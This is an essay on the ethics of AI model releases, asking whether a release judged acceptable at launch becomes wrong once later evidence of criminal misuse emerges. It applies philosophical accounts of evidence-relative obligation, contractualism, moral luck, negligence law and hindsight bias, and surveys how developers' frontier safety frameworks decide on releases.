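# Whether a release decision must stay acceptable as new evidence of risk emerges

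## What is being judged when a release is called acceptable

AI developers usually test a new model before they release it, partly to learn whether it could help people commit crimes. If the remaining risk looks small enough relative to the benefits, they call it acceptable and release the model. More evidence emerges as users discover abilities the tests missed and criminals try things no tester thought of, so a judgment that looked sound at launch can look poor a year later. Philosophers have long argued about how to judge actions whose risks the person acting could only estimate, and much of that argument applies to releasing AI models.

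Suppose a developer spends months testing a model, finds little cause for alarm, and releases it. A year later the developer learns that criminals are using the model to trick people out of their savings. (Misuse of released models is not hypothetical: in August 2026 Semafor relayed a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI to plan attacks.) Some people will say that the developer was at fault, and others that it could not have known. They may not even be disagreeing, because "fault" can refer to any of four questions:

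- Was the release permissible?
- Is the developer to blame?
- May the model stay available, now that the developer knows about the fraud?
- What does anyone owe to the people who lost their savings?

Someone who does a permissible thing for a bad reason may still deserve blame. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses a doctor whose dying patient is in great pain and wants a drug that will end both the pain and the patient's life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, Scanlon thinks that if giving the drug is permissible, it remains so when the doctor is hoping for an inheritance, though the hope counts against the doctor's character. On his account, people deserve blame when their actions show attitudes that damage the relations others can have with them. So a developer that ran excellent tests only because its investors were nervous might have released its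 model permissibly and still have shown, in whatever way a company can, that it cared little about fraud victims. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids aiming at some harms that it permits as side effects, would reply that an agent's aims sometimes do affect permissibility.

What happened to the victims is a separate question. In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, the philosopher Johann Frick compares two equally drunk drivers, Lara and Ursula, each with a 2% chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely, but Ursula kills a child. Many people feel that Ursula deserves more blame, although she had no more control over the outcome than Lara did. Frick proposes that the two behaved equally badly, but that Ursula wronged the child far more seriously than Lara wronged anyone.

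Both drivers acted wrongly, though, so their cases don't show what a developer owes after a permissible release. A better comparison is a case Frick takes from Joel Feinberg. A hiker in a sudden, life-threatening storm breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep from freezing. The hiker acts permissibly but still has a duty to pay for the furniture. If that is right, showing that a release was permissible is not enough to defeat the victims' claims against the developer. The comparison is imperfect because the hiker burned the furniture personally, whereas criminals, not the developer, directly caused the victims' financial losses.

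When the developer decides whether the model may stay available, it is making a new decision with another year of evidence. It can consistently hold that it was right to release the model and that it must now withdraw it.

### By the evidence, or by all the facts

The question "Was the release permissible?" is still ambiguous. In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" for people who act without knowing all the relevant facts. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates these senses with a baby and a piece of candy that, unknown to anyone nearby, contains a deadly poison. An adult who kindly lets the baby enjoy the candy does something disastrous that looked harmless on the evidence, while an adult who snatches it away out of spite saves the baby's life.

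In Parfit's terms, an act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Leaving the baby alone is wrong in the first sense but not in the second. Parfit also defines a *belief-relative* sense, which depends on what the agent actually believes. This sense is too lenient for judging releases, because a release would count as acceptable even if the developer had skipped its tests, as long as it sincerely thought its model harmless.

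A release can reasonably be judged on *launch-time information*, meaning what the developer knew, or would have known after reasonable inquiry, when it released the model. If another laboratory had found a weakness and kept quiet about it, it would be odd to hold that against a developer with no means of finding out. But a developer that declined to look is still responsible for what reasonable inquiry would have found, just as an adult is responsible for not reading a candy wrapper marked as poisonous. The beliefs in Parfit's definition must also include beliefs about chances. If the tests leave a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, the evidence supports believing that there is a 2% chance, and the developer may not round it down to zero and treat the model as safe.

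The Philosophers' Magazine article questions whether "wrong" has so many senses. It considers keeping a single sense and asking whether an act was wrong *given* the evidence or *given* all the facts, but finds this hard to make precise because the weight of any one fact depends on others. For example, how far a promise binds depends on whether the promiser made it freely. The article finds neither option satisfactory. The choice between them matters little for releases, since on either option the same release can be right given the evidence and wrong given all the facts. Later reports of fraud clearly bear on whether the release was right given all the facts, but it is much less clear that they can affect whether it was right given the evidence.

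### What the developer can still control, and what the release adds

The release decision is the choice to make a model available to others in a given form and with given safeguards, so the form is part of what people judge. In a *hosted release*, the developer runs the model, and people use it through a website or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. In an *open-weight release*, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds.

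According to the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers of closed models can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model. Developers who release a model's weights openly lose these options permanently. They can still ask hosting platforms to take the weights down, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts as a way to limit malicious access, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep them.

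*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It adds that the useful question is often which release channel to use. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then offered it more widely and through an API, and published the weights last. If a model moves into the framework's "unacceptable" category after its weights are out, the framework advises focusing on defences in the wider ecosystem, since the release cannot be reversed. This advice addresses what to do next but doesn't settle whether the release was a mistake.

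A developer that hosts its model can do more when it discovers misuse, but hosting does not prevent misuse. Semafor described the AI that the militants were using as mostly closed.

Judging a release also requires a comparison with what people could already do without it, because some of the frauds would have happened anyway. The risk that the release adds is its *marginal risk*. If swindlers could get the same help from a model already on the market, a new one adds little risk, even if the frauds are serious. Zhang points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that the comparison needs a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

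For example, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. By Zhang's account, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and other open-weight models did about as well. That level of ability is worrying, but it was a modest addition to what people could already download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small, but conceded that its estimate was noisy, partly because it could not give every comparison model the same adversarial training. It also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release seeming to add much risk.

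The baseline for judging how much risk a model adds also changes. A model that added real risk at launch may add almost none a year later if criminals have acquired equivalents by then. That could make it more acceptable to leave the model up, but it wouldn't make the original decision any better.

### Justifying a release to each person

So far nothing has settled how much risk is acceptable, or to whom. Scanlon's *contractualism*, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers one way to decide. It says that an act is wrong if any principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. In other words, people should act in ways they can justify to each affected person individually. Scanlon intends this as an account of what people owe to each other, not of all morality.

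A *complaint* is one person's objection to a principle, based on what the principle does to that person. Having a complaint is not enough to make rejecting the principle reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden another person more, a reasonable person in my place withdraws the objection.

Principles are general, so the judgment applies to a rule such as "developers may release a model when careful testing leaves only a small chance of serious misuse". The complaints that count are those that people in a given position would typically have. Someone who loses their savings to fraud has a serious complaint against this rule, which must be weighed against what other people would each lose under a stricter one. If each would lose only a little convenience, the fraud victim's complaint is weightier. It may not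 be if some of them would lose something at least as important as the victim's savings, such as a diagnosis that no doctor had been able to make.

People can object both to how a rule affects their welfare and to how it treats them. If a rule let developers test for fraud against the rich and ignore fraud against the poor, poor people could object to the unequal treatment as well as to any money they lost.

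On Scanlon's view, people cannot pool their complaints. His best-known example is a choice between leaving an innocent person to suffer electric shocks and interrupting a televised sporting event that millions are enjoying. The viewers' combined disappointment does not outweigh the shocks, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the victim's.

### The release in numbers

Invented numbers make it easier to see where these views differ. Suppose the model is either low-risk or high-risk and, given the information available at launch, there is a 2% chance that it is high-risk. The units are arbitrary, and "harm" means harm beyond what criminals would have done without the model.

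| Type of model | Chance at launch | Benefit per year | Expected misuse harm per year | Net per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 98% | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| High-risk | 2% | 10 | 200 | −190 |

The developer does not know which row it is in, so it weights the two harms by their chances. The expected value of a year's availability is

10 − (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 200) = 10 − 4.98 = +5.02.

Most of the expected harm (4 units out of 4.98) comes from the unlikely row. If the chance of that outcome were about 4.5% instead of 2%, the expected value would fall to zero. No real developer has figures this precise. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" in its report on models with widely available weights.

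If totals decide what is permissible, releasing the model was better than withholding it on the evidence, but worse on the facts if the model is high-risk. (Strictly, the fact-relative verdict should use the harm that actually occurs, and a high-risk model might happen to cause little. The example uses the type of model for simplicity.) The sum compares release only with no release, so a more restricted release might have been better still. Because even a low-risk model brings some misuse, a report of fraud does not by itself show whether the model is low-risk or high-risk, though it may be a reason to revise the 2%.

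A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would naturally let the +5.02 settle the matter. Contractualists dispute adding up benefits and harms across people. Ten units of benefit might be a trivial convenience for each of several million users or a few lives saved, and two hundred units of harm might be one death or thousands of petty thefts. The formula treats these cases alike, but a contractualist needs to compare the strongest complaint any person would have against the release with the strongest complaint any person would have against withholding it. Contractualists also disagree with each other about multiplying by 2%, because some measure a person's complaint by that person's prospects and others by what people end up suffering.

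Refusing to add up people's complaints also causes problems. In the standard example, a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, and five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. Each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown, so a contractualist who never adds complaints together seems to have no reason to save the five rather than the one. Some have accepted that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Others argue that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that tossing a coin would then treat the remaining four as if they were not there. Critics doubt that this argument works without adding complaints together. Even if it does, it only breaks ties between equal complaints, so it doesn't apply when a release would give a million users a convenience but lose one person their savings.

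## The case for judging a release only on what could be known at launch

The lifeguard can at least see where the swimmers are. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot see which row of the table it is in, and many philosophers think that this affects what the developer ought to do, as well as how much blame it deserves afterwards. If they are right, reports of fraud that arrive a year after launch cannot make the release wrong. Their argument goes roughly like this:

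1. What people ought to do, in the sense that matters when they are making up their minds, must be able to guide their choice.
2. Only evidence available to them when they choose can guide it.
3. So what they ought to do depends on that evidence and not on facts beyond it.
4. Evidence that emerges after the choice was not available when they made it.
5. So it cannot make the choice wrong.

The argument excludes only facts that the developer could not have taken into account when it decided to release. If investigators later find an email in which an engineer warned of fraud before the launch, they can use it without disputing the argument, because it shows what the developer knew at the time.

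### A drug the doctor knows is not the best

Most of the controversy is about the first three steps. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, defends the first by considering how deliberation ends. Someone can consistently believe "I ought to do this, relative to what I know" and "I ought not to do it, relative to all the facts". But nobody can rationally intend both to do something and not to do it. So there must be one "ought" that settles what to intend, and Kiesewetter asks which body of information it depends on.

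Objectivists hold that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts. G. E. Moore, an early objectivist, thought this view could still guide people, because they can reasonably conclude that they ought to do whatever will probably turn out best. In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson published an example in which that advice is terrible.

Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a skin condition that is bothersome but not dangerous. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. Nearly everyone agrees that she should prescribe A. Yet A is the only drug she knows is not in fact the best, because one of the other two would cure him.

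Some invented values show how badly Moore's advice does here. Let relief be worth 8, a complete cure 10, and John's death −1,000. Drug A is worth about 8. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

But a doctor looking for the drug most likely to be best would pick B or C, since each has a one-half chance of being the best drug in fact and A has none. Even if Jill were 99% sure that B was the cure, prescribing it would have an expected value of −0.1, far below A's. She would have to be about 99.8% sure before B had the higher expected value.

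*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) gives a more everyday example, a blind junction on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through would very probably turn out best, but drivers still shouldn't do it. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Drivers need to know how much worse a crash is than a short delay, which a ranking doesn't show.

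A developer can easily be in Jill's position. In the invented example from the previous section, full release had an expected value of +5.02 a year. Suppose the developer could instead offer the model only to vetted customers. This would bring benefits of 6 a year, with misuse harm of 0.2 if the model is low-risk and 20 if it is high-risk.

| Option | Net if low-risk (98%) | Net if high-risk (2%) | Expected value |
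|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +9 | −190 | +5.02 |
| Restricted release | +5.8 | −14 | +5.40 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The restricted release has the highest expected value, so anyone who decides by expected value should choose it. Yet it is never the best option given the model's actual risk, because full release would have been better if the model is low-risk, and withholding it would have been better if the model is high-risk. A critic who judged the decision only by the actual risk could therefore condemn the developer either way.

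Objectivists usually reply by separating what people ought to do from what they deserve blame for. On this view, Jill would deserve blame for gambling with B or C, even though one of them is the drug she ought to prescribe. Kiesewetter objects that this does not explain how Jill should reach the sensible choice, and may even lead her away from it. A doctor who accepted objectivism would believe that she ought not to prescribe A, and rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. If she were rational, she would therefore rule out A and have to accept a 50% risk of killing John to treat his skin.

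Not everyone finds the example decisive. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) notes that Fred Feldman discusses a case with the same structure and insists that the right act is still the one that is in fact best. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) quotes an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, another objectivist. Billy comes home at nine every evening and flips the switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, flipping the switch releases a flash of electricity next door and badly burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson holds that Billy was obligated not to flip the switch, while Scanlon holds that flipping it was permissible because Billy could not have known that it would hurt anyone.

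If Thomson is right, a developer could violate an obligation by releasing a model whose danger no test would have revealed. As Kiesewetter points out, Thomson would then have to accept that someone can violate a moral obligation while being entirely rational and blameless. That position is consistent, but it would make "wrong" a much weaker criticism than most people intend when they say a company was wrong to release something.

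### Does the standard really guide anyone?

Mason agrees that rightness depends on evidence, but she doesn't think the need for guidance shows this. She argues that people ought to do what would be best given the beliefs, probabilities and values that a reasonable person in their situation would have. Real people are often less reasonable than that, so they may not be able to use this standard to decide what to do.

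In an example adapted from *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011), Jill, a doctor, has three treatments to choose from. Treatment E will probably cost the patient a foot. Of F and G, one will cure the patient and the other will kill. Jill has enough evidence to work out which is which, and she knows that a more reasonable doctor would do so, but she can't. So she knows that E is not the best choice by the evidence-relative standard, yet she has good reason to choose it, because picking F or G at random might kill the patient. The evidence-relative standard fails to guide her choice, just as objectivism did in Jackson's example. Michael Zimmerman, one of the best-known defenders of evidence-relative obligation, significantly revised his view in response to Smith's challenge, according to a review of his book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*.

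A defender could weaken the argument's first step to require only that the standard be able to guide a reasonable person. The conclusion about releases would still follow, because even a reasonable person has no evidence from the future. But an objectivist would ask why it is fair to set aside Jill's poor reasoning but not her ignorance.

Mason's own argument rests on the distinction between how good an outcome is and whether someone ought to bring it about, not on guidance. It would be better if John took the drug that cures him, but Jill shouldn't prescribe B or C, because she shouldn't take a substantial risk of killing him. Nearly everyone shares this judgment, which suggests that morality covers risk itself, rather than only ranking outcomes and leaving uncertainty to common sense. This looks like firmer support for judging releases on launch-time information. It implies that a developer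 which exposes people to an unjustified risk has already acted wrongly at launch, even if nobody ever misuses the model. It also implies that a developer did nothing wrong if it took only a justified risk and things went badly.

Jackson's example has limited reach because it needs a second-best option. Mason compares absolute moral rules to a recipe for Victoria sponge, which can allow brown sugar in place of white but has no alternative for a cook with no eggs. Kiesewetter similarly argues against Zimmerman that if acts are right because they conform to a rule, an act either conforms or it doesn't, with nothing in between. Contractualism looks like a theory of this kind, since someone either could reasonably reject a principle or could not. Contractualists therefore need to ask whether the principles themselves should refer to evidence, rather than just borrow the verdict about Jill. Scanlon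 thinks permissibility depends on the agent's evidence, but contractualists disagree over how to measure complaints, which leaves room for other answers.

### When someone else knows better

People who ask for advice usually hope to hear from someone who knows more than they do. This is a problem for the view that what people ought to do depends on their own evidence.

Kolodny and MacFarlane describe ten miners who are all in one of two shafts as floodwater approaches. Rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten survive, and if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides and only one miner dies. The rescuers have no idea which shaft the miners are in, so they ought to block neither. Then an adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A arrives and tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft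 A." The adviser seems to be right and to be disagreeing with the rescuers. But if "ought" refers to what the rescuers' evidence supports, the adviser's statement is false.

Kolodny and MacFarlane object that if the rescuers and the adviser used "ought" in different senses, they would be talking past each other, like someone in Miami who says "It is warm here" and someone in Anchorage who answers "No, it isn't". Two senses would also not be enough, because every new adviser could require another. Suppose a second adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow. This adviser can see that leaving both shafts open might drown all ten, and that blocking shaft A will save nine wherever they are. "You ought to block shaft A" is good advice here too, although blocking it is certainly not the best action given all the facts, and the rescuers' own evidence doesn't support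 it either.

In *Is Moral Obligation Objective or Subjective?* (2006), Zimmerman argues that people ought to maximise expected value, rather than actual value or what they believe to be actual value. One of his two answers to the objection from advice, proposed in 2008, is that when Jill's colleague Jack knows which drug is the cure and tells her to prescribe it, he says something false but is morally justified in saying it. This is hard to believe because, as Kiesewetter says, people would regard Jack's advice as correct, not as a well-meant lie.

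In 2014, Zimmerman argued that when Jill asks Jack what she ought to do, she is asking what she would be obliged to do later if both of them did everything they ought to do in the meantime. Jack ought to share what he knows, and Jill ought then to prescribe the cure, so he can truthfully tell her to prescribe it. Kiesewetter responds with a version in which Jack refuses to help. Jill knows that she would now be prescribing the cure if Jack had behaved as he should, so on Zimmerman's reading the safe drug is definitely the wrong answer to her question. Yet a conscientious doctor with an unhelpful colleague would obviously prescribe the safe drug.

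Kiesewetter's own solution is that what Jill ought to do this afternoon depends on the evidence she will have then, which may be better than the evidence she has now. Jack can truthfully say that she ought to prescribe the cure because, by the time she writes the prescription, he will have told her which drug it is. If she can't hear him, she ought to prescribe the safe drug. If she hears him but doesn't believe him, the answer depends on whether her distrust is justified. If it isn't, she has the evidence and is failing to use it.

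This solution suits releases well. If an outside researcher warns a developer about fraud the week before launch, the warning changes what the developer ought to do, as long as the developer has no good reason to distrust it, but a researcher who discovers the fraud a year later is too late to advise anyone about the launch. Kiesewetter thinks that letting past obligations depend on information someone might have gained years later would go against the spirit of an evidence-relative view.

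Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer a relativist account, which is less favorable to the developer. On this account, the truth of an "ought" claim depends on the information relevant in the context where someone *assesses* it. If a developer said at launch, "We ought to release this," the claim might have been true as assessed then, but a critic who assesses the same sentence a year later, knowing about the fraud, could correctly call it false.

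That helps the critic less than it appears to, even though it seems to give later evidence the power that the launch-time standard denies it. A third person with still more information might reverse the critic's verdict, and neither verdict would show that the developer failed to do something with the evidence it had. Kiesewetter also objects that relativism implies many incompatible truths about what one person ought to do at one time. He reads an unpublished companion paper by Kolodny and MacFarlane as accepting that the agent's own evidence can be what matters when advice is impossible. That condition always holds after a launch, because it is then too late to advise the developer on whether to go ahead.

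### What the developer should have found out

Launch-time information includes what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, and an evidence-relative view can explain this without an extra rule. A developer that has not studied fraud knows that it hasn't, so its evidence includes its own ignorance, and it can investigate before deciding. Kiesewetter gives the example of a journalist who ought to double-check a story before publishing it, but who would have no such duty if she knew for certain that the story was true. On his account of obligations about future actions, whether a developer ought in January to plan a release for June depends on the evidence it would have in June if it had done everything it had decisive reason to do in the meantime. If it had decisive reason to run a test in March, the result that test would have produced counts, even if the developer never runs it.

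American negligence law has a famous formula for deciding how much care is enough. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had been ashore for most of a day. When the case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reached a federal appeals court in 1947, Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's responsibility depended on the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

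*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours. The formula is correct as written only if the precaution would prevent the accident altogether. If the precaution would only make the accident less likely, *P* should be the reduction in probability.

Suppose the developer in the invented example could commission a study of how criminals might use its model to commit fraud. The study, including the delay it causes, would cost 1 unit. If the model is high-risk the study will certainly detect this, and the developer will then withhold the model, avoiding a net loss of 190 in the first year. At launch there is a 2% chance that the model is high-risk, so the study is worth

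0.02 × 190 = 3.8 units.

This is well above what it costs, so the developer would be negligent to skip it. If the study would detect a high-risk model only one time in five, it would be worth 0.76 units, and by Hand's formula the developer may leave it out. (Contractualists will object to this sum for the same reason that they object to adding up the benefits and harms of the release.)

A developer may skip a study that would have found nothing. It was negligent not to check, but the release still passes the test because reasonable inquiry would have supported it. The developer's duty to investigate is separate from its decision to release, so people can criticise it for failing to investigate without claiming that the release was a mistake.

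The case is more serious if the study would have revealed the danger. Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* discusses a similar case, in which a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and causes blindness. The latest issue of his medical journal explained the danger, but he hadn't read it. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", because it leaves him ignorant of the danger when he later treats the baby.

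Philosophers disagree about when people deserve blame for what they do in ignorance. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that they do only if the ignorance traces back to an occasion when they knew they were acting wrongly. If they are right, a developer that never thought about fraud might escape blame. Its release would still have been impermissible, because the standard depends on what a reasonable inquiry would have found, not on what the developer happened to think of.

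### Judging the launch after the outcome is known

Anyone who investigates a launch after reports of misuse has to estimate how likely the misuse seemed beforehand, which people do badly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who weren't told the outcome. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, or as other students who didn't know it would, and they still overestimated how predictable it had been.

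Later experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) are in one way more troubling, because participants knew everything the decision-maker had known. In one case, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died, although those whom Baron and Hershey asked generally thought that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

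Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom judged the same decisions with good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it online with 692 people and showed each person only one kind of outcome, so that noticing the contrast could not affect the ratings. People again rated decisions as better when the outcome was good. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists this as a successful replication.

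Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight changes how people apply a legal standard. They told participants that a city should pay for a precaution against flooding if a flood was more than 10% likely. Some participants took part in an imaginary hearing before any flood, and 24% of them thought the city should take the precaution. Others acted as jurors after a flood, with comparable evidence about the risk, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not having taken it. A third group received instructions meant to counteract the effect of hindsight, but these made no significant difference.

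Hindsight can easily change a verdict under Hand's formula. The weaker fraud study was worth 0.76 units and cost 1, so skipping it was reasonable. A juror who has just heard from fraud victims might think the danger had looked 4% likely rather than 2%. The study would then seem worth 1.52 units, and the juror would find the developer negligent for a decision that was reasonable on the evidence.

These experiments show that people who sincerely try to apply the launch-time standard will tend to judge too harshly after a bad outcome. They do not show that outcomes are irrelevant to right and wrong, and Thomson could accept all the results and still hold that Billy ought not to have flipped the switch. An investigator who wants to apply the launch-time standard fairly would do better to start from records made before the launch, such as test results and internal warnings, than from a sense that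 the developer must have seen the harm coming.

### Bad luck and regret

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised a different challenge in a pair of 1976 papers, which is that letting outcomes affect moral judgment may not always be a bias. Much of what people are responsible for depends on luck, as it did for Frick's two drunk drivers, and it isn't obvious that morality can do without this kind of responsibility.

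Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander would not, however sorry the bystander was. Williams calls this *agent-regret*, the regret people feel about harm their own actions caused, which often brings a wish to make amends. Other people will try to console the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, but they would also think something was wrong with him if he agreed too readily and drove on.

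This case does not help show that a careful release became wrong. Williams stipulates that the driver is not at fault, and the example is interesting because the driver's regret makes sense anyway. Nagel says that a driver entirely without fault will feel terrible but need not reproach himself, and he does not count this as bad *moral* luck. In Nagel's own example, the driver is slightly at fault because he hasn't had his brakes checked recently. He will blame himself severely for this neglect if he kills a child because he cannot stop in time, but he has little to reproach himself with if no child runs into the road.

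On the argument so far, bad luck increases the blame for an existing fault but doesn't put an innocent driver at fault. Similarly, an AI developer that skipped an obviously worthwhile study might deserve much more blame if fraud follows. A developer that took proper care might feel agent-regret, or whatever equivalent a company can have, and the law might make it pay compensation without finding it at fault. Neither the regret nor the compensation would imply that it should have decided differently on the evidence it had.

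Nagel's more general worry is harder to answer. Luck also affects what evidence people have, so the launch-time standard does not get rid of it. One developer may learn of a weakness only because another laboratory happens to publish it in time, while a developer that launched a month earlier had no chance to learn of it. The first would then act wrongly by releasing the same model that the second released permissibly. A defender can accept this, because the standard depends on what a developer could reasonably have done in its situation, and developers' situations can differ through no merit of their own.

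Williams's other example challenges the standard more directly. He imagines a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti, when nobody can know whether he will become a great artist. Williams suggests that if Gauguin succeeds, he may have a justification for leaving that he would lack if he failed, so whether he was justified depends on something he couldn't know when he left. The kind of failure matters too. An injury on the journey that stopped him from painting wouldn't show that his project was mistaken, but his turning out to have no great gift would. A critic might similarly say that a developer gambles on its model being safe, and that the gamble has no justification if the model proves inherently dangerous.

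But Williams allows that success might justify Gauguin in his own eyes and still leave him unable to justify himself to the people he hurt, including his family. Contractualism is about what people can justify to each other. A developer who took an excessive risk could not justify it to the people it endangered by telling them that nothing happened in the end. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why bad luck should make a reasonable risk unjustifiable.

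## How AI developers and regulators judge releases in practice

The largest AI developers have published rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. In following them, they record what they tested and why they accepted the remaining risk. These records are a substantial starting point for judging a recent launch by what the developer knew at the time. The developers have also promised to reassess models that are already public, though these promises are looser.

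The rules mostly concern extreme harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, and the company covers other harms elsewhere, such as in its usage policy. The fraudsters in the running example would probably not do enough damage in any one incident to count, though a thousand separate swindles could cost more than $1 billion altogether. Even so, these documents are the best public evidence of what developers think makes a release acceptable.

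### From thresholds to a system card

Developers start with *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protection if a model had them. Anthropic's first threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

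OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at Critical in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had said earlier that Astra might reach this level, and made the classification only after more testing.

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help cause a catastrophe, so OpenAI begins with tests it can run at scale, which measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. Some of these can help rule the ability out, but they can't establish that the model has it, so the company also considers evidence from human experts and outside evaluators. It treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI has sometimes treated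 a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

This affects how a developer can defend its decision later. If it knew before launch that its tests tend to understate what a model can do, it also knew that an unpleasant surprise was possible. It may have had no way to foresee a particular kind of fraud, but it couldn't reasonably have reached the 2% in the running example by assuming that its tests had found everything.

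If a model is over a threshold, the developer asks how much risk would remain with safeguards in place. For its first threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous uses), rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI will not deploy a model until its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leaders can reject this advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's scaling policy, make the final decision. The September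 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to an internal governance body.

These procedures depend on having people to carry them out. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also presents the argument that such work should be spread out because a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

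When a developer launches a model, it publishes a *system card*, which reports the results of tests of the model's abilities and safety. Developers also decide not to release some models. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that, for safety reasons, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Developers have changed their minds about how strict the test should be. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated what it would do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should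 do. It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on.

Anthropic can now defend a release partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from other companies' models, but the policy makes this defence somewhat harder to use. Anthropic must say so when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the risk report. The disclosure rule partly answers OpenAI's worry about a long series of small steps, because Anthropic must at least acknowledge when the total risk is significant.

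### What prompts a second look

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists testing after deployment among the things that developers' policies cover. It also lists commitments to halt development of a model if its dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards are ready, but none of the three developers' frameworks has a rule that requires withdrawing a model people already use.

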